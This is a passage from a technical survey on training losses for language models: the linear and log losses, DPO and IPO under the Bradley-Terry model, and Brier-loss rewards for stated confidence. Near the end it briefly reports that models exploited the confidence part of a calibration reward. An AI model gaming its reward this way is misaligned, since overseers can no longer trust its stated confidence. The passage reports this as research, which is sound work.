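Li and colleagues' test may have favoured the linear loss on mathematics. They sampled solutions at a temperature of 1, so a model trained with the log loss sometimes drew an improbable token, and one bad token can ruin a long solution. Training with the linear loss makes such tokens rarer, much as a low sampling temperature does. A fairer comparison would also sample the log-loss model at a low temperature. For medicine and the puzzles, they always took the most likely token, so both the decoding method and the strength of the base model differed from the mathematics test. Strength probably still matters, since the linear loss's advantage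 on mathematics was larger for a 32-billion-parameter model than for a 3-billion-parameter one under the same test.

They found a similar trend in general instruction tuning, where a judge compared answers from the two versions of each model. The linear version's length-adjusted win rate was 41.0 percent at 3 billion parameters, 49.6 percent at 7 billion and 57.5 percent at 14 billion. But the learning rate was fifty times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, so size was not the only difference.

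Their argument also concerns noise in the demonstrations. Using a simplified model of the very start of training, they prove that the linear loss can improve a strong base model more than the log loss does, but only if enough of the labels are wrong. In an experiment on multiple-choice science questions, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 95.0 percent with the log loss and 93.4 percent with the linear loss. After they added what they describe as small amounts of label noise, the log-loss score fell to 27.0 percent and the linear-loss score to 91.6 percent. The size of the log-loss drop is puzzling. If one label in ten were wrong at random, the log-loss target would still give the right answer a probability of about 0.9, and a model near that target would nearly always choose it. The drop therefore probably depends on the kind of noise or the training settings, and isn't a general property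 of the log loss.

### Dynamic fine-tuning

In 2025, before Li and colleagues' study, Wu and colleagues proposed dynamic fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues regard as essentially the linear loss. It multiplies the log loss of each token by the model's current probability of that token, and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The result is

q(y) × (q(v) − 1) if v = y, and q(y) × q(v) otherwise

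which is exactly the gradient of the linear loss.

The weighting formula for instruction tuning shows why this sharpens the distribution. With fixed weights w(v), the target is proportional to p(v) w(v), but here the weights are the model's own probabilities and change as it learns. Suppose the data are split 60/40 between two tokens and the model starts at 0.5 for each. If training reached the minimum for the current weights before updating them, each round would multiply the first token's odds by 1.5, and its probability would go from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.69, 0.77, and eventually approach 1.

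This can also correct a wrong initial preference, but slowly. If the model starts with a probability of only 0.1 for the more common token, that token would take six such rounds to become the most likely, whereas the log loss has a target of 0.6 from the start.

### Long reasoning traces

Yu and colleagues found that the linear loss can fail even in mathematics, where Li and colleagues had found it most useful. They compared it with the log loss on three sets of worked solutions: short ones averaging 426 tokens, medium ones averaging 1,337 and long ones averaging 9,062. The long solutions came from a model that reasons at length before answering, and they contain many words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the model reconsiders a step. The table below gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the log loss first in each cell and the linear loss second.

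| Base model | Short solutions | Medium solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

On short solutions the linear loss gained between 8.5 and 14.6 points. On medium solutions the gain was at most 1.3 points, and on long solutions the linear loss was worse for every model. The choice of demonstrations mattered more than the loss: all four models did better with the log loss on medium solutions than with the linear loss on short ones. (The short solutions also came from a different source, and Yu and colleagues trained on them for one epoch instead of three.)

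Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to hard tokens, which are tokens the model gives a low probability. They argue that these are mostly noise in short solutions, but in long ones they often mark a change of direction that the model needs to learn, and the linear loss gives them too little weight. As evidence, they note that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama wrote much longer responses after training on long solutions with the linear loss than with the log loss. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 29,000 tokens with the linear loss and 14,000 with the log loss, which suggests that it often failed to stop. But Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, averaging about 6,000 tokens with the linear loss and 12,000 with the log loss.

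The target of the linear loss could explain both changes. Suppose demonstrators write "Wait" after 20 percent of their steps. A model that matches the log-loss target writes it equally often, but a model that matches the linear target never writes it if another token is always more likely, so it stops reconsidering its work and writes less. If the uncommon token is the one that ends the response, the model keeps writing. This explanation is untested, and Yu and colleagues did not tune the training settings separately for each loss, so the settings could explain some of the difference.

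### What happens to the probabilities

Like memorisation, the linear loss can make a model overconfident without lowering its accuracy. If 70 percent of demonstrators choose the first of two answers, a model that minimises the linear loss gives that answer a probability of 1 instead of 0.7, but its most likely answer stays the same.

For a below 1, a developer could in principle undo the sharpening by raising the model's probabilities to the power 1 − a and rescaling them. At a = 0.5, this turns 0.69 and 0.31 back into 0.60 and 0.40. For a of 1 or more, the target shows only which token is most likely, so the frequencies can't be recovered. Real models don't fully reach the target, so temperature scaling on held-out examples might still repair part of the damage. Shao and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues report no calibration measurements for their models, so their results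 don't show how large the damage is in practice.

Li and colleagues report the average probability of the demonstrators' tokens after training. On mathematics, it was higher with the linear loss, which they take as evidence that this loss captures the training distribution well. But that average is one minus the linear loss, so a model trained on the linear loss should score well on it. A model can also score higher by departing from the true frequencies. If demonstrators choose one token 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that assigns those probabilities averages 0.52, while one that puts all its probability on the first token averages 0.60.

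The experiments of Yu and colleagues give indirect evidence of a loss of variety. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem and recorded both the average accuracy and the share of problems that at least one sample solved. After training on correct solutions of medium length, the results were:

| Base model | Average accuracy, log / linear | Solved at least once, log / linear |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.5 / 30.7 | 57.5 / 56.6 |
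| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 / 44.1 | 69.6 / 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 / 39.6 | 68.1 / 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2 / 29.6 | 60.7 / 61.7 |

The linear loss raised average accuracy for every model but reduced the share of problems solved at least once for three of the four. For Qwen3-4B, that share was no higher than the 62.8 percent measured before fine-tuning. Sharpening would produce this pattern, because a model that nearly always takes the same approach gains little from a second attempt. The lower share matters for developers who plan to follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which needs some correct samples to reward.

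### Losses that flatten the target

Other improper losses move the target towards an even split. The focal loss, which researchers introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, is

L(q, y) = −(1 − q(y))^γ ln q(y)

with γ above 0. The extra factor shrinks the loss on tokens that the model already predicts well, so training concentrates on hard ones. With γ = 2 and a 60/40 split, setting the derivatives equal as before gives a target of about 0.54 and 0.46, so a model that reached it would be underconfident. Li and colleagues accordingly place the focal loss at the opposite end from the linear loss and expect it to suit weak base models, but this is an inference from its gradients, and they did not train models with it.

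Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, flatten the target to keep a model's answers varied. Under the log loss, each step lowers the softmax input of every token that did not occur by an amount proportional to the token's probability q(v). Their method, GEM, replaces q(v) with c(v), a second distribution proportional to q(v)^(1/β), where β is usually between 0 and 1. With β in that range, GEM lowers the inputs of the most probable tokens more than the log loss does, and those of improbable tokens less. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third occurs. The log loss lowers the fourth token's input by 0.1, while GEM with β = 0.5 lowers it by 0.03. At β = 1, GEM is the same as the log loss.

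Averaged over the data, the change in each input is zero when c(v) = p(v). The target is therefore

q(v) proportional to p(v)^β

With β = 0.5, a 60/40 split becomes 55/45. The same distribution minimises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence (with p and q swapped) minus an entropy bonus. Li, Qiu and colleagues group GEM with the linear loss because both rely on what the model learned in pretraining, but GEM makes the target distribution more even, while the linear loss makes it more concentrated.

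GEM is meant to counter the drop in variety that often follows instruction tuning with the log loss. A model that reached the log loss's target would be as varied as the demonstrators, so the drop must come from demonstrators who vary less than the base model, or from memorisation when each prompt has only one recorded response. GEM slows memorisation. If the recorded token has a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative has 0.1, the log loss raises the recorded token's logit by 0.1 per unit step, while GEM with β = 0.5 raises it by about 0.01. With β = 0, GEM stops raising the logit once the recorded token is the most likely.

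In tests on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, GEM performed about as well as the log loss on the tasks it was trained for and produced more varied responses. When Llama-3.1-8B could make several attempts, GEM improved its results by 5 points in chat and 8 points in programming, and the model often needed only half as many samples to match the results of log-loss training. GEM also reduced forgetting of abilities from pretraining by 83 percent.

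## Cross-entropy on human comparisons

Training on human comparisons also uses the log loss, applied to which of two responses a judge picked. The loss is strictly proper for the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other, not for how often the model should produce each response. Under direct preference optimization (DPO), a response that 80 percent of judges prefer can become a million times as probable as its rival. The estimates also depend on an assumption about how judges choose, and they can rank responses wrongly when judges have different tastes.

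### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose a developer samples two responses, A and B, to a prompt from an instruction-tuned model. If she asks a hundred judges which they prefer and eighty pick A, the preference probability for A is about 0.8. She can't ask a hundred judges about every pair, so she trains a reward model, which gives each response a number and predicts the judges' picks from those numbers.

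The prediction usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the responses have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge picks A is

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is a softmax with two entries. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) shows that it depends only on the reward gap d = r(A) − r(B):

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

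According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers often build the reward model from the instruction-tuned model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the program computes both rewards and applies the log loss to the judge's pick:

−ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

If the winner has a reward of 1.2 and the loser 0.5, the gap of 0.7 gives the judge's pick a predicted probability of 0.67, for a loss of 0.40. As with tokens, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the outcome, so training pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down, each with a strength of 0.33.

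If a fraction η of judges pick A, the expected loss for this pair is

−η ln σ(d) − (1 − η) ln(1 − σ(d))

This is the forecaster's expected log loss for rain, with σ(d) as her report. It has its only minimum at σ(d) = η, so the reward-model loss is strictly proper for the preference probability. Solving for the gap gives

d = ln[η / (1 − η)]

The right side is the log-odds of the preference. Agreement of 80 percent gives a gap of ln 4, or 1.39, and agreement of 99 percent gives 4.60.

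Comparisons determine only the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, so a response with a reward of 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. Developers often set the overall level by shifting the rewards so that they average zero.

The gap also measures how many judges prefer a response, not how much better they think it is. If 99 percent prefer a response for a trivial improvement in punctuation and 80 percent prefer one for avoiding a serious error, the punctuation produces the larger gap.

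### Reward with a penalty

The next step is to train the language model to write responses with high rewards. If reward were the only aim, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-reward response, which may be unlike anything the judges saw and therefore have an unreliable reward. Developers subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model. Write q₀ for the reference model. For each prompt, the aim is to maximise

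Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/q₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, and the positive number β sets its weight.

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

q*(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ q₀(u) exp(r(u)/β) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln[q*(y)/q₀(y)] + β ln Z

Putting this into the objective cancels q₀ and leaves

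β ln Z − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/q*(y)]

Z does not depend on q, and the remaining sum is the divergence between q and q*, which is zero only if they are equal. The best model is therefore q*. Instruction tuning would have the same target if the developer trained on samples from the reference model and weighted each response by exp(r(y)/β).

For two responses, Z cancels. If the rewards follow Bradley-Terry, the odds are

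q*(A)/q*(B) = [q₀(A)/q₀(B)] × [η/(1 − η)]^(1/β)

The table shows the odds in favour of A when the reference model gives both responses the same probability.

| β | 60% of judges prefer A | 80% of judges prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | about 1.1 trillion to 1 |

Only β = 1 reproduces the judges' split. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, which gives about a million to one.

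For long responses, a ratio of a million to one requires only a small difference in probability per token. If A and B have 100 tokens each, A's tokens need to be, on average, only 15 percent more probable than B's. For a one-token answer, the same ratio means that the model practically never gives the less popular answer.

### Direct preference optimization

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. Developers have therefore approximated q* with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the reward model. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new responses from the language model during training.

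Rafailov and colleagues start from the expression for r(y) above. In the gap between two rewards, the term β ln Z appears twice and cancels, so the gap depends only on the probabilities that q* and q₀ give to the two responses. They then replace q* with the model in training, q. For a comparison in which the judge picked w over l, the loss is

−ln σ(β ln[q(w)/q₀(w)] − β ln[q(l)/q₀(l)])

Each term inside σ acts as a reward computed from the language model itself. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function has an equivalent in this form, differing only by an added constant for each prompt.

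Training starts with q = q₀, so both rewards are zero, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Each step pushes ln q(w) up and ln q(l) down with strength β(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the judge's pick. With β = 0.1, the strength is 0.05 at the start. Once the model predicts 0.8 for A, the strength is 0.02 for comparisons that A wins and 0.08 for those it loses. If 80 percent of judges pick A, these opposing pushes cancel on average.

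Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It did at least as well as reinforcement learning in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. A simpler method that raised ln q(w) and lowered ln q(l) without varying the strength of the update as DPO does could make the model's text degenerate.

The loss depends on the two probabilities only through their ratio, so the preferred response may become less probable. Suppose both responses start at 10^−20, and after training the preferred one is at 10^−22 and the rejected one at 10^−28. Their ratio is now a million to one, which corresponds to 80 percent agreement at β = 0.1, but the preferred response is a hundred times less probable than before. The lost probability goes to other responses, which the judges may never have seen. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) reports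 that when six Llama models were trained with DPO, a training step could lower the score of the preferred response or raise that of the rejected one. The paper proves a weaker guarantee, that near a well-behaved minimum of the loss, adding a comparison with a very small weight cannot lower the winner's score relative to the loser's.

A fall in the preferred response's probability can be correct, because if both responses are poor, q* also moves probability from them to better ones. But comparisons between two poor responses don't identify those better ones.

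*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reference model can also outweigh the judges. Suppose the reference model makes A a hundred times less probable than B, and 80 percent of judges prefer A. With β = 1, the optimal trained model still writes B 25 times as often as A, but with β = 0.1 it writes A about 10,000 times as often as B.

DPO still seems to optimise the same objective as penalised reinforcement learning in the first case, although Yang and colleagues conclude that it does not. In their formulas, the expression for r(y) is an identity whichever response the reference model favours, and they acknowledge that penalised reinforcement learning also ends up favouring B. The problem lies in the penalty, which the two methods share. Yang and colleagues propose adding constraints that encourage the model to make the preferred response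 more probable outright, which changes the shared objective.

### Two claims about properness

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, write that "the log-loss of DPO is strictly proper". Nakkiran and colleagues, who found a DPO model miscalibrated, say it was not trained with a proper loss. The two statements are compatible because they concern different forecasts.

Zhou and colleagues apply calibration to the forecast of the judge's pick, which is σ of the gap between the two DPO rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues apply it to the probability that the model gives an answer, which they compare with how often that answer is correct. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and 80 percent of judges prefer A. A model that minimizes the DPO loss with β = 0.1 forecasts that a judge will pick A with probability 0.8, which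 is calibrated. The same model writes A with probability 0.999999, which would be calibrated only if A were the correct answer in all but one case in a million.

The figure of 0.8 can still be recovered from the probabilities. The log-odds of A are 13.9 in the trained model and 0 in the reference model, and multiplying the difference by β = 0.1 gives 1.39, or ln 4, which is the log-odds of 0.8. But this requires both models and the value of β, and someone who only samples responses sees A nearly every time.

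The same calculation may explain why DPO made confidence less reliable in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. In their classification tasks, the preferred response was the correct label and the rejected response was a random wrong label, with β = 0.05. Suppose the model can't distinguish between a group of questions with the same two possible labels, and the first label is correct for 70 percent of them. Supervised fine-tuning has a target probability of 0.7 for that label. DPO raises the 7-to-3 odds to the power 1/β = 20, so if the reference model gives both labels equal probability, the target odds are about 23 million to one. Xie and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to the model exploiting the reward, but the exponent alone would be enough to cause severe overconfidence. A short training run may stop well before reaching that target.

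This departure from frequencies is partly deliberate. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of people believe a misconception, a developer doesn't want the model to assert it half the time.

### Unanimous judges and IPO

If all judges pick A, then η = 1 and the log-odds are infinite. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and never reaches a minimum. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, include this case when they describe the loss's minimum but have to exclude it from their main theorems.

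If a data set contains only one judgement per pair, every pair looks unanimous, even when judges would disagree. A model that can fit each pair separately then lowers its training loss by widening every gap. In DPO, this makes the penalty ineffective, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, however large β is. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues from 2024 in which DPO's rewards grew towards infinity and even preferred responses often ended up with almost no probability. A developer can limit the damage by stopping training early, but the size of the gaps then depends on when training stops.

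Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization, or IPO, to prevent this. As Bareilles and colleagues write it, IPO replaces the log loss with

(1 − d)²

where d is the winner's reward minus the loser's, computed as in DPO. If a fraction η of judges pick A over B, the expected loss is η(1 − d)² + (1 − η)(1 + d)², and setting its derivative to zero gives d = 2η − 1. The gap therefore never has to exceed 1. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the two methods have these targets:

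| Judges who prefer A | Odds of A under DPO | Odds of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 80% | about 1 million to 1 | 403 to 1 |
| 99% | about 9 × 10^19 to 1 | about 18,000 to 1 |
| 100% | infinite | about 22,000 to 1 |

The IPO loss is four times the Brier loss if we read a gap of d as a forecast that the judge picks A with probability (1 + d)/2. As long as the gap stays between −1 and 1, the IPO loss is therefore also strictly proper for the preference probability, and it is bounded for the same reason as the Brier loss.

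Bareilles and colleagues note that, as a side effect, another win for A pulls the gap back towards 1 if it is already wider than 1. IPO also makes its own assumption about how judges choose. If 80 percent prefer A to B and 80 percent prefer B to C, each gap is 0.6, so the gap between A and C would have to be 1.2, which corresponds to an impossible probability of 1.1.

### Preferences that no rewards fit

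Under Bradley-Terry, the two reward gaps of ln 4 in this example add up to ln 16, so judges should prefer A to C with probability 16/17, or 94 percent. But judges might prefer A to C only 80 percent of the time, for instance if one judge in five picks at random from a different set of concerns each time. Then no rewards match all three preferences, even though most judges agree on the order A, B, C.

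Wills and colleagues measure such failures with the curl, which for three responses A, B and C is the sum of the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. If the log-odds are differences between rewards, each reward is added once and subtracted once, so the curl is zero. In the example, it is ln 4 + ln 4 − ln 4 = ln 4. Wills and colleagues prove that preferences follow Bradley-Terry if and only if the curl is zero for almost every triple.

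A reward model fitted to the three pairs in equal numbers minimizes its loss by predicting about 73 percent for A over B and for B over C, and 87 percent for A over C. Its average loss is then 0.017 higher than that of a forecaster who predicts 80 percent for each pair. Larger networks and more data can't remove this excess, because it comes from giving each response a single score.

Wills and colleagues show that the excess due to this cause is, in general, at most one twenty-fourth of the average squared curl. They also prove that it is at least a certain multiple of that average, but only when the true and predicted probabilities both stay away from 0 and 1.

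Accuracy here means how often DPO raises the probability of the judge's pick relative to the other response, compared with the reference model. It falls short of the best possible accuracy by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. An excess of 0.017 allows a shortfall of up to 19 percentage points, although the fitted rewards in the example have no shortfall because they rank all three responses correctly. Accuracy on comparisons can improve without the model's own responses improving.

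When Bradley-Terry fails, the rewards also depend on which pairs the developer chose. If she rarely compares A with C, the fitted probabilities move towards 80 percent for the other two pairs and 94 percent for A over C. If Bradley-Terry holds, how often she compares each pair doesn't change the target.

### Judges with different tastes

Disagreement between groups of judges can even reverse the order of two responses. Suppose 60 percent of judges rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A reward model fitted to all three pairs equally often predicts the following:

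| Comparison | Judges who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The model gives B a higher reward than A, although most judges prefer A to B and rank A first overall. The difference in reward is only 0.31, but with β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the trained model would produce B about 21 times as often as A.

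Siththaranjan and colleagues explained this in 2023. They showed that when judges differ in ways the data do not record, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here orders them by their average win rate against all the others. The average win rate is 60 percent for A, 70 percent for B and 20 percent for C.

The proof follows from the gradient of the log loss. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. If the data contain all pairs equally often, this means that

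Σ σ(r(A) − r(u)) = Σ P(A over u)

where both sums run over the other responses u, and P is the actual share of judges. The model thus gets each response's average win rate right, even if it gets every individual pair wrong. Its predicted win rate for a response rises with that response's reward, so the order of the rewards must be the order of the actual win rates. The same argument applies to IPO, with (1 + d)/2 in place of σ(d), so changing the loss wouldn't put A first.

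B may be a reasonable compromise, since 40 percent of judges rank A last. But the developer didn't choose this voting rule, and its result depends on which other responses she included. Without C, the reward model would put A ahead of B. She also can't tell from the rewards that there were two groups of judges. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, credit Gölz and colleagues with showing that DPO effectively acts as a Borda count and can therefore represent a diverse group of judges badly.

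### Models that cannot tell responses apart

A limited model can misrank responses even when Bradley-Terry holds. Mohri and Zhong consider models that give nearly equal rewards to some pair of responses, such as two paraphrases. Suppose that judges always prefer the first paraphrase, but no parameter setting makes the reward gap wider than 0.01. The lowest possible log loss is then 0.688. A model that gives both the same reward has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher, but it misranks them if ties count as a win for the second.

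They prove that, for models of this kind, a small excess in loss does not guarantee a small excess in ranking errors on every data set. The guarantee from Wills and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it measures the excess against the best possible predictor, not the best one the model can represent. In the example, that excess is 0.693, since a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

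This is a worst case, built from a single pair on which all judges agree. Judges probably disagree about near-identical responses, and misranking them does little harm. The theorem is therefore only weak evidence that DPO ranks most pairs badly.

Mohri and Zhong propose requiring the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a margin that grows as the responses differ more in meaning. They report a head-to-head win rate of 58.5 percent for the resulting method. But a margin changes how reward gaps correspond to preference probabilities. If the loss is −ln σ(d − 1), where d is again the winner's reward minus the loser's, and 80 percent of comparisons favor the same response, the expected loss is lowest at a reward gap of 2.15 instead of 1.39. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert that gap to a preference probability of 90 percent, even though the agreement is 80 percent.

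### Other losses and choice models

Many variants of DPO replace the log loss but still assume Bradley-Terry. Zhou and colleagues ask which losses can be paired with which models of choice. They write the loss as ψ(−d), where d is the winner's reward minus the loser's. In DPO, ψ(−d) = ln(1 + exp(−d)) = −ln σ(d).

A proper loss for two outcomes has one part for each outcome. Write L₁(p) for the loss if the event occurs after a forecast of p, and L₀(p) for the loss if it does not. The main theorem states that for any strictly increasing ψ, and any strictly increasing function F that turns a reward gap into a probability, there is a strictly proper loss whose second part satisfies

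ψ(z) = L₀(F(z))

The formula fixes L₀, and the proof constructs L₁ to match. If the functions are smooth, reporting a true probability p is optimal only if p L₁′(p) + (1 − p) L₀′(p) = 0. Given any increasing L₀, we can solve this for L₁′ and integrate to get L₁. Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers can choose ψ without tying it to a particular model of choice, and that ψ need not be convex. However, ψ must keep increasing, which excludes IPO's loss because that loss rises again when the gap exceeds 1.

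The theorem doesn't imply that training with ψ recovers the preference probability under every choice model. Take the exponential loss, exp(−d), with Bradley-Terry. Then L₀(p) = p/(1 − p), and the matching part is L₁(p) = ln[(1 − p)/p]. Together they are strictly proper, but training never uses L₁. It applies exp(−d) to the winner's gap, whichever response wins. If 80 percent of judges prefer A, the expected loss is

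0.8 exp(−d) + 0.2 exp(d)

where d is now A's reward minus B's. The minimum is at d = ln 2, which Bradley-Terry reads as a preference probability of two thirds. To get 0.8, we would have to use σ(2d) as the choice model. The problem does not arise when the two parts mirror each other, so that L₁(p) = L₀(1 − p), and the choice model treats both responses alike. The log loss with Bradley-Terry meets both conditions.

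Zhou and colleagues also generalise the penalty. They require that a trained model be the best starting point for another round of training, whatever the new rewards are, and show that the penalty must then be the Bregman divergence of a proper loss. The Kullback-Leibler penalty comes from the log loss. It is the only such penalty, up to scale, for which a response's reward depends on its own probability but not on those of other responses. This follows from a version of the locality theorem with weaker assumptions than Bernardo's.

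Their choice models allow judges to abstain, so the probabilities of picking A and picking B may sum to less than one. This suits pairs that a judge finds hard to compare. Under Bradley-Terry, the judge must pick one even for these pairs.

There is little evidence on how well such losses perform. In their only experiment, which they call a toy, Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with three versions of a non-convex loss and compared each with the exponential loss. A language model judged the responses, and the non-convex versions won 44.6, 54.5 and 53.0 percent of the comparisons, averaged over two runs. They did not compare these losses with DPO's log loss.

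## Scoring rules as rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. Developers can create one by subtracting the Brier loss of the stated confidence from the correctness reward. The model then earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being right. With the log loss instead, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence can earn more than the likeliest answer with accurate confidence. In experiments, scoring-rule rewards made models much better calibrated on questions like those in training, but improved calibration less reliably on other kinds. Common training steps, such as rescaling the rewards, can change which stated confidence earns the most.

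### Rewards for correct answers

Suppose a model answers a question and adds a stated confidence q. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for mathematics and factual questions, a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p, whatever the value of q. A model that is right 60 percent of the time earns 0.6 on average whether it always states 0.6 or always states 1, so training puts no pressure on the stated number. (A wild guess also earns more than admitting ignorance.)

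Once the model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so the probability p is the share of right answers among cases the model can't tell apart.

### Correctness minus the Brier loss

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a scoring rule to this reward and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Write c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

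c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is therefore

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p, so the best confidence to report is the true probability of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose Canberra is right with probability 0.7 and Sydney with probability 0.3. Answering Canberra with confidence 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while answering Sydney with confidence 0.3 gives 0.09.

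Damani and colleagues train with GRPO, which samples several responses to the same question and compares their rewards. Suppose the model writes four responses to the question about Australia's capital:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Sydney | 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.93 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.33 |

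Training makes the first two responses more probable and the last two less probable. On this question alone, the best response is Canberra with full confidence. The model's confidence moves towards p because training also includes questions that it can't distinguish from this one but on which its most probable answer is wrong, and high confidence lowers the reward on those questions.

The reward also equals 2cq − q², so a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one given with the same confidence q. That difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1. RLCR may therefore reward accuracy less strongly on questions where the model already states low confidence.

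### Why the log loss fails here

With the log loss, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). The best report is still q = p, because the reward for correctness doesn't depend on q. But the expected reward of an honest model is now p minus the entropy of p, which behaves very differently from p²:

| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier loss | Expected reward with log loss |
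|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the log loss, a model that gives its best answer and an honest confidence has a negative expected reward when its chance of success is between 0 and about 0.65. At a chance of 0.5, the expected reward is −0.19. The model can instead earn exactly 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as a fruit as the capital of Australia, and stating a confidence of 0. The forecaster in the weather example had no such option, because she couldn't choose which event to forecast.

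Damani and colleagues prove a general condition on λ, the reward for a right answer, which was 1 above. If a model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is λp − H(p), where H is the arch from Savage's theorem. This reward rises with p as long as the slope of H never exceeds λ. The slope at p is the loss for a right answer minus the loss for a wrong one, both at a stated confidence of p. For the Brier loss the slope is 1 − 2p, which is never above 1, so λ = 1 is just large enough. With λ = 0.5, a wrong answer with zero confidence would earn more than an honestly reported answer whose chance of being right is between zero and one half.

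For the log loss, the slope is ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Raising λ from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold from 0.65 to about 0.018, but no finite λ removes it. Clipping the stated confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 limits the slope to 6.9, so λ = 7 is enough to remove the threshold.

The proof also requires the reward for a right answer to be the same at every confidence. If a developer tried to encourage decisive answers by giving q instead of 1 for a right answer, and still subtracted the Brier loss, the best report would be 1.5p, up to a maximum of 1. A model with a 0.5 chance of being right would then state 0.75. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a general class of rewards in which the value of a right answer may vary with confidence, and reports that models exploited the confidence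 part of the reward on practical data sets. Some later methods, including *RL-ARC* (2026), keep the original form.

### Experiments with RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They encouraged this format with an additional reward that had the same weight as the calibration reward.

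Their first data set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both needed paragraphs, a third had one and a third neither, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. For comparison, they trained the same base model with the correctness reward alone and prompted it for a confidence afterwards. They also trained a second language model as a classifier to predict when the first model's answers were right.

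The table gives results on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present, and average results on six other data sets. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA Brier loss | HotpotQA calibration error | Other data: accuracy | Other data: calibration error |
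|---|---|---|---|---|---|
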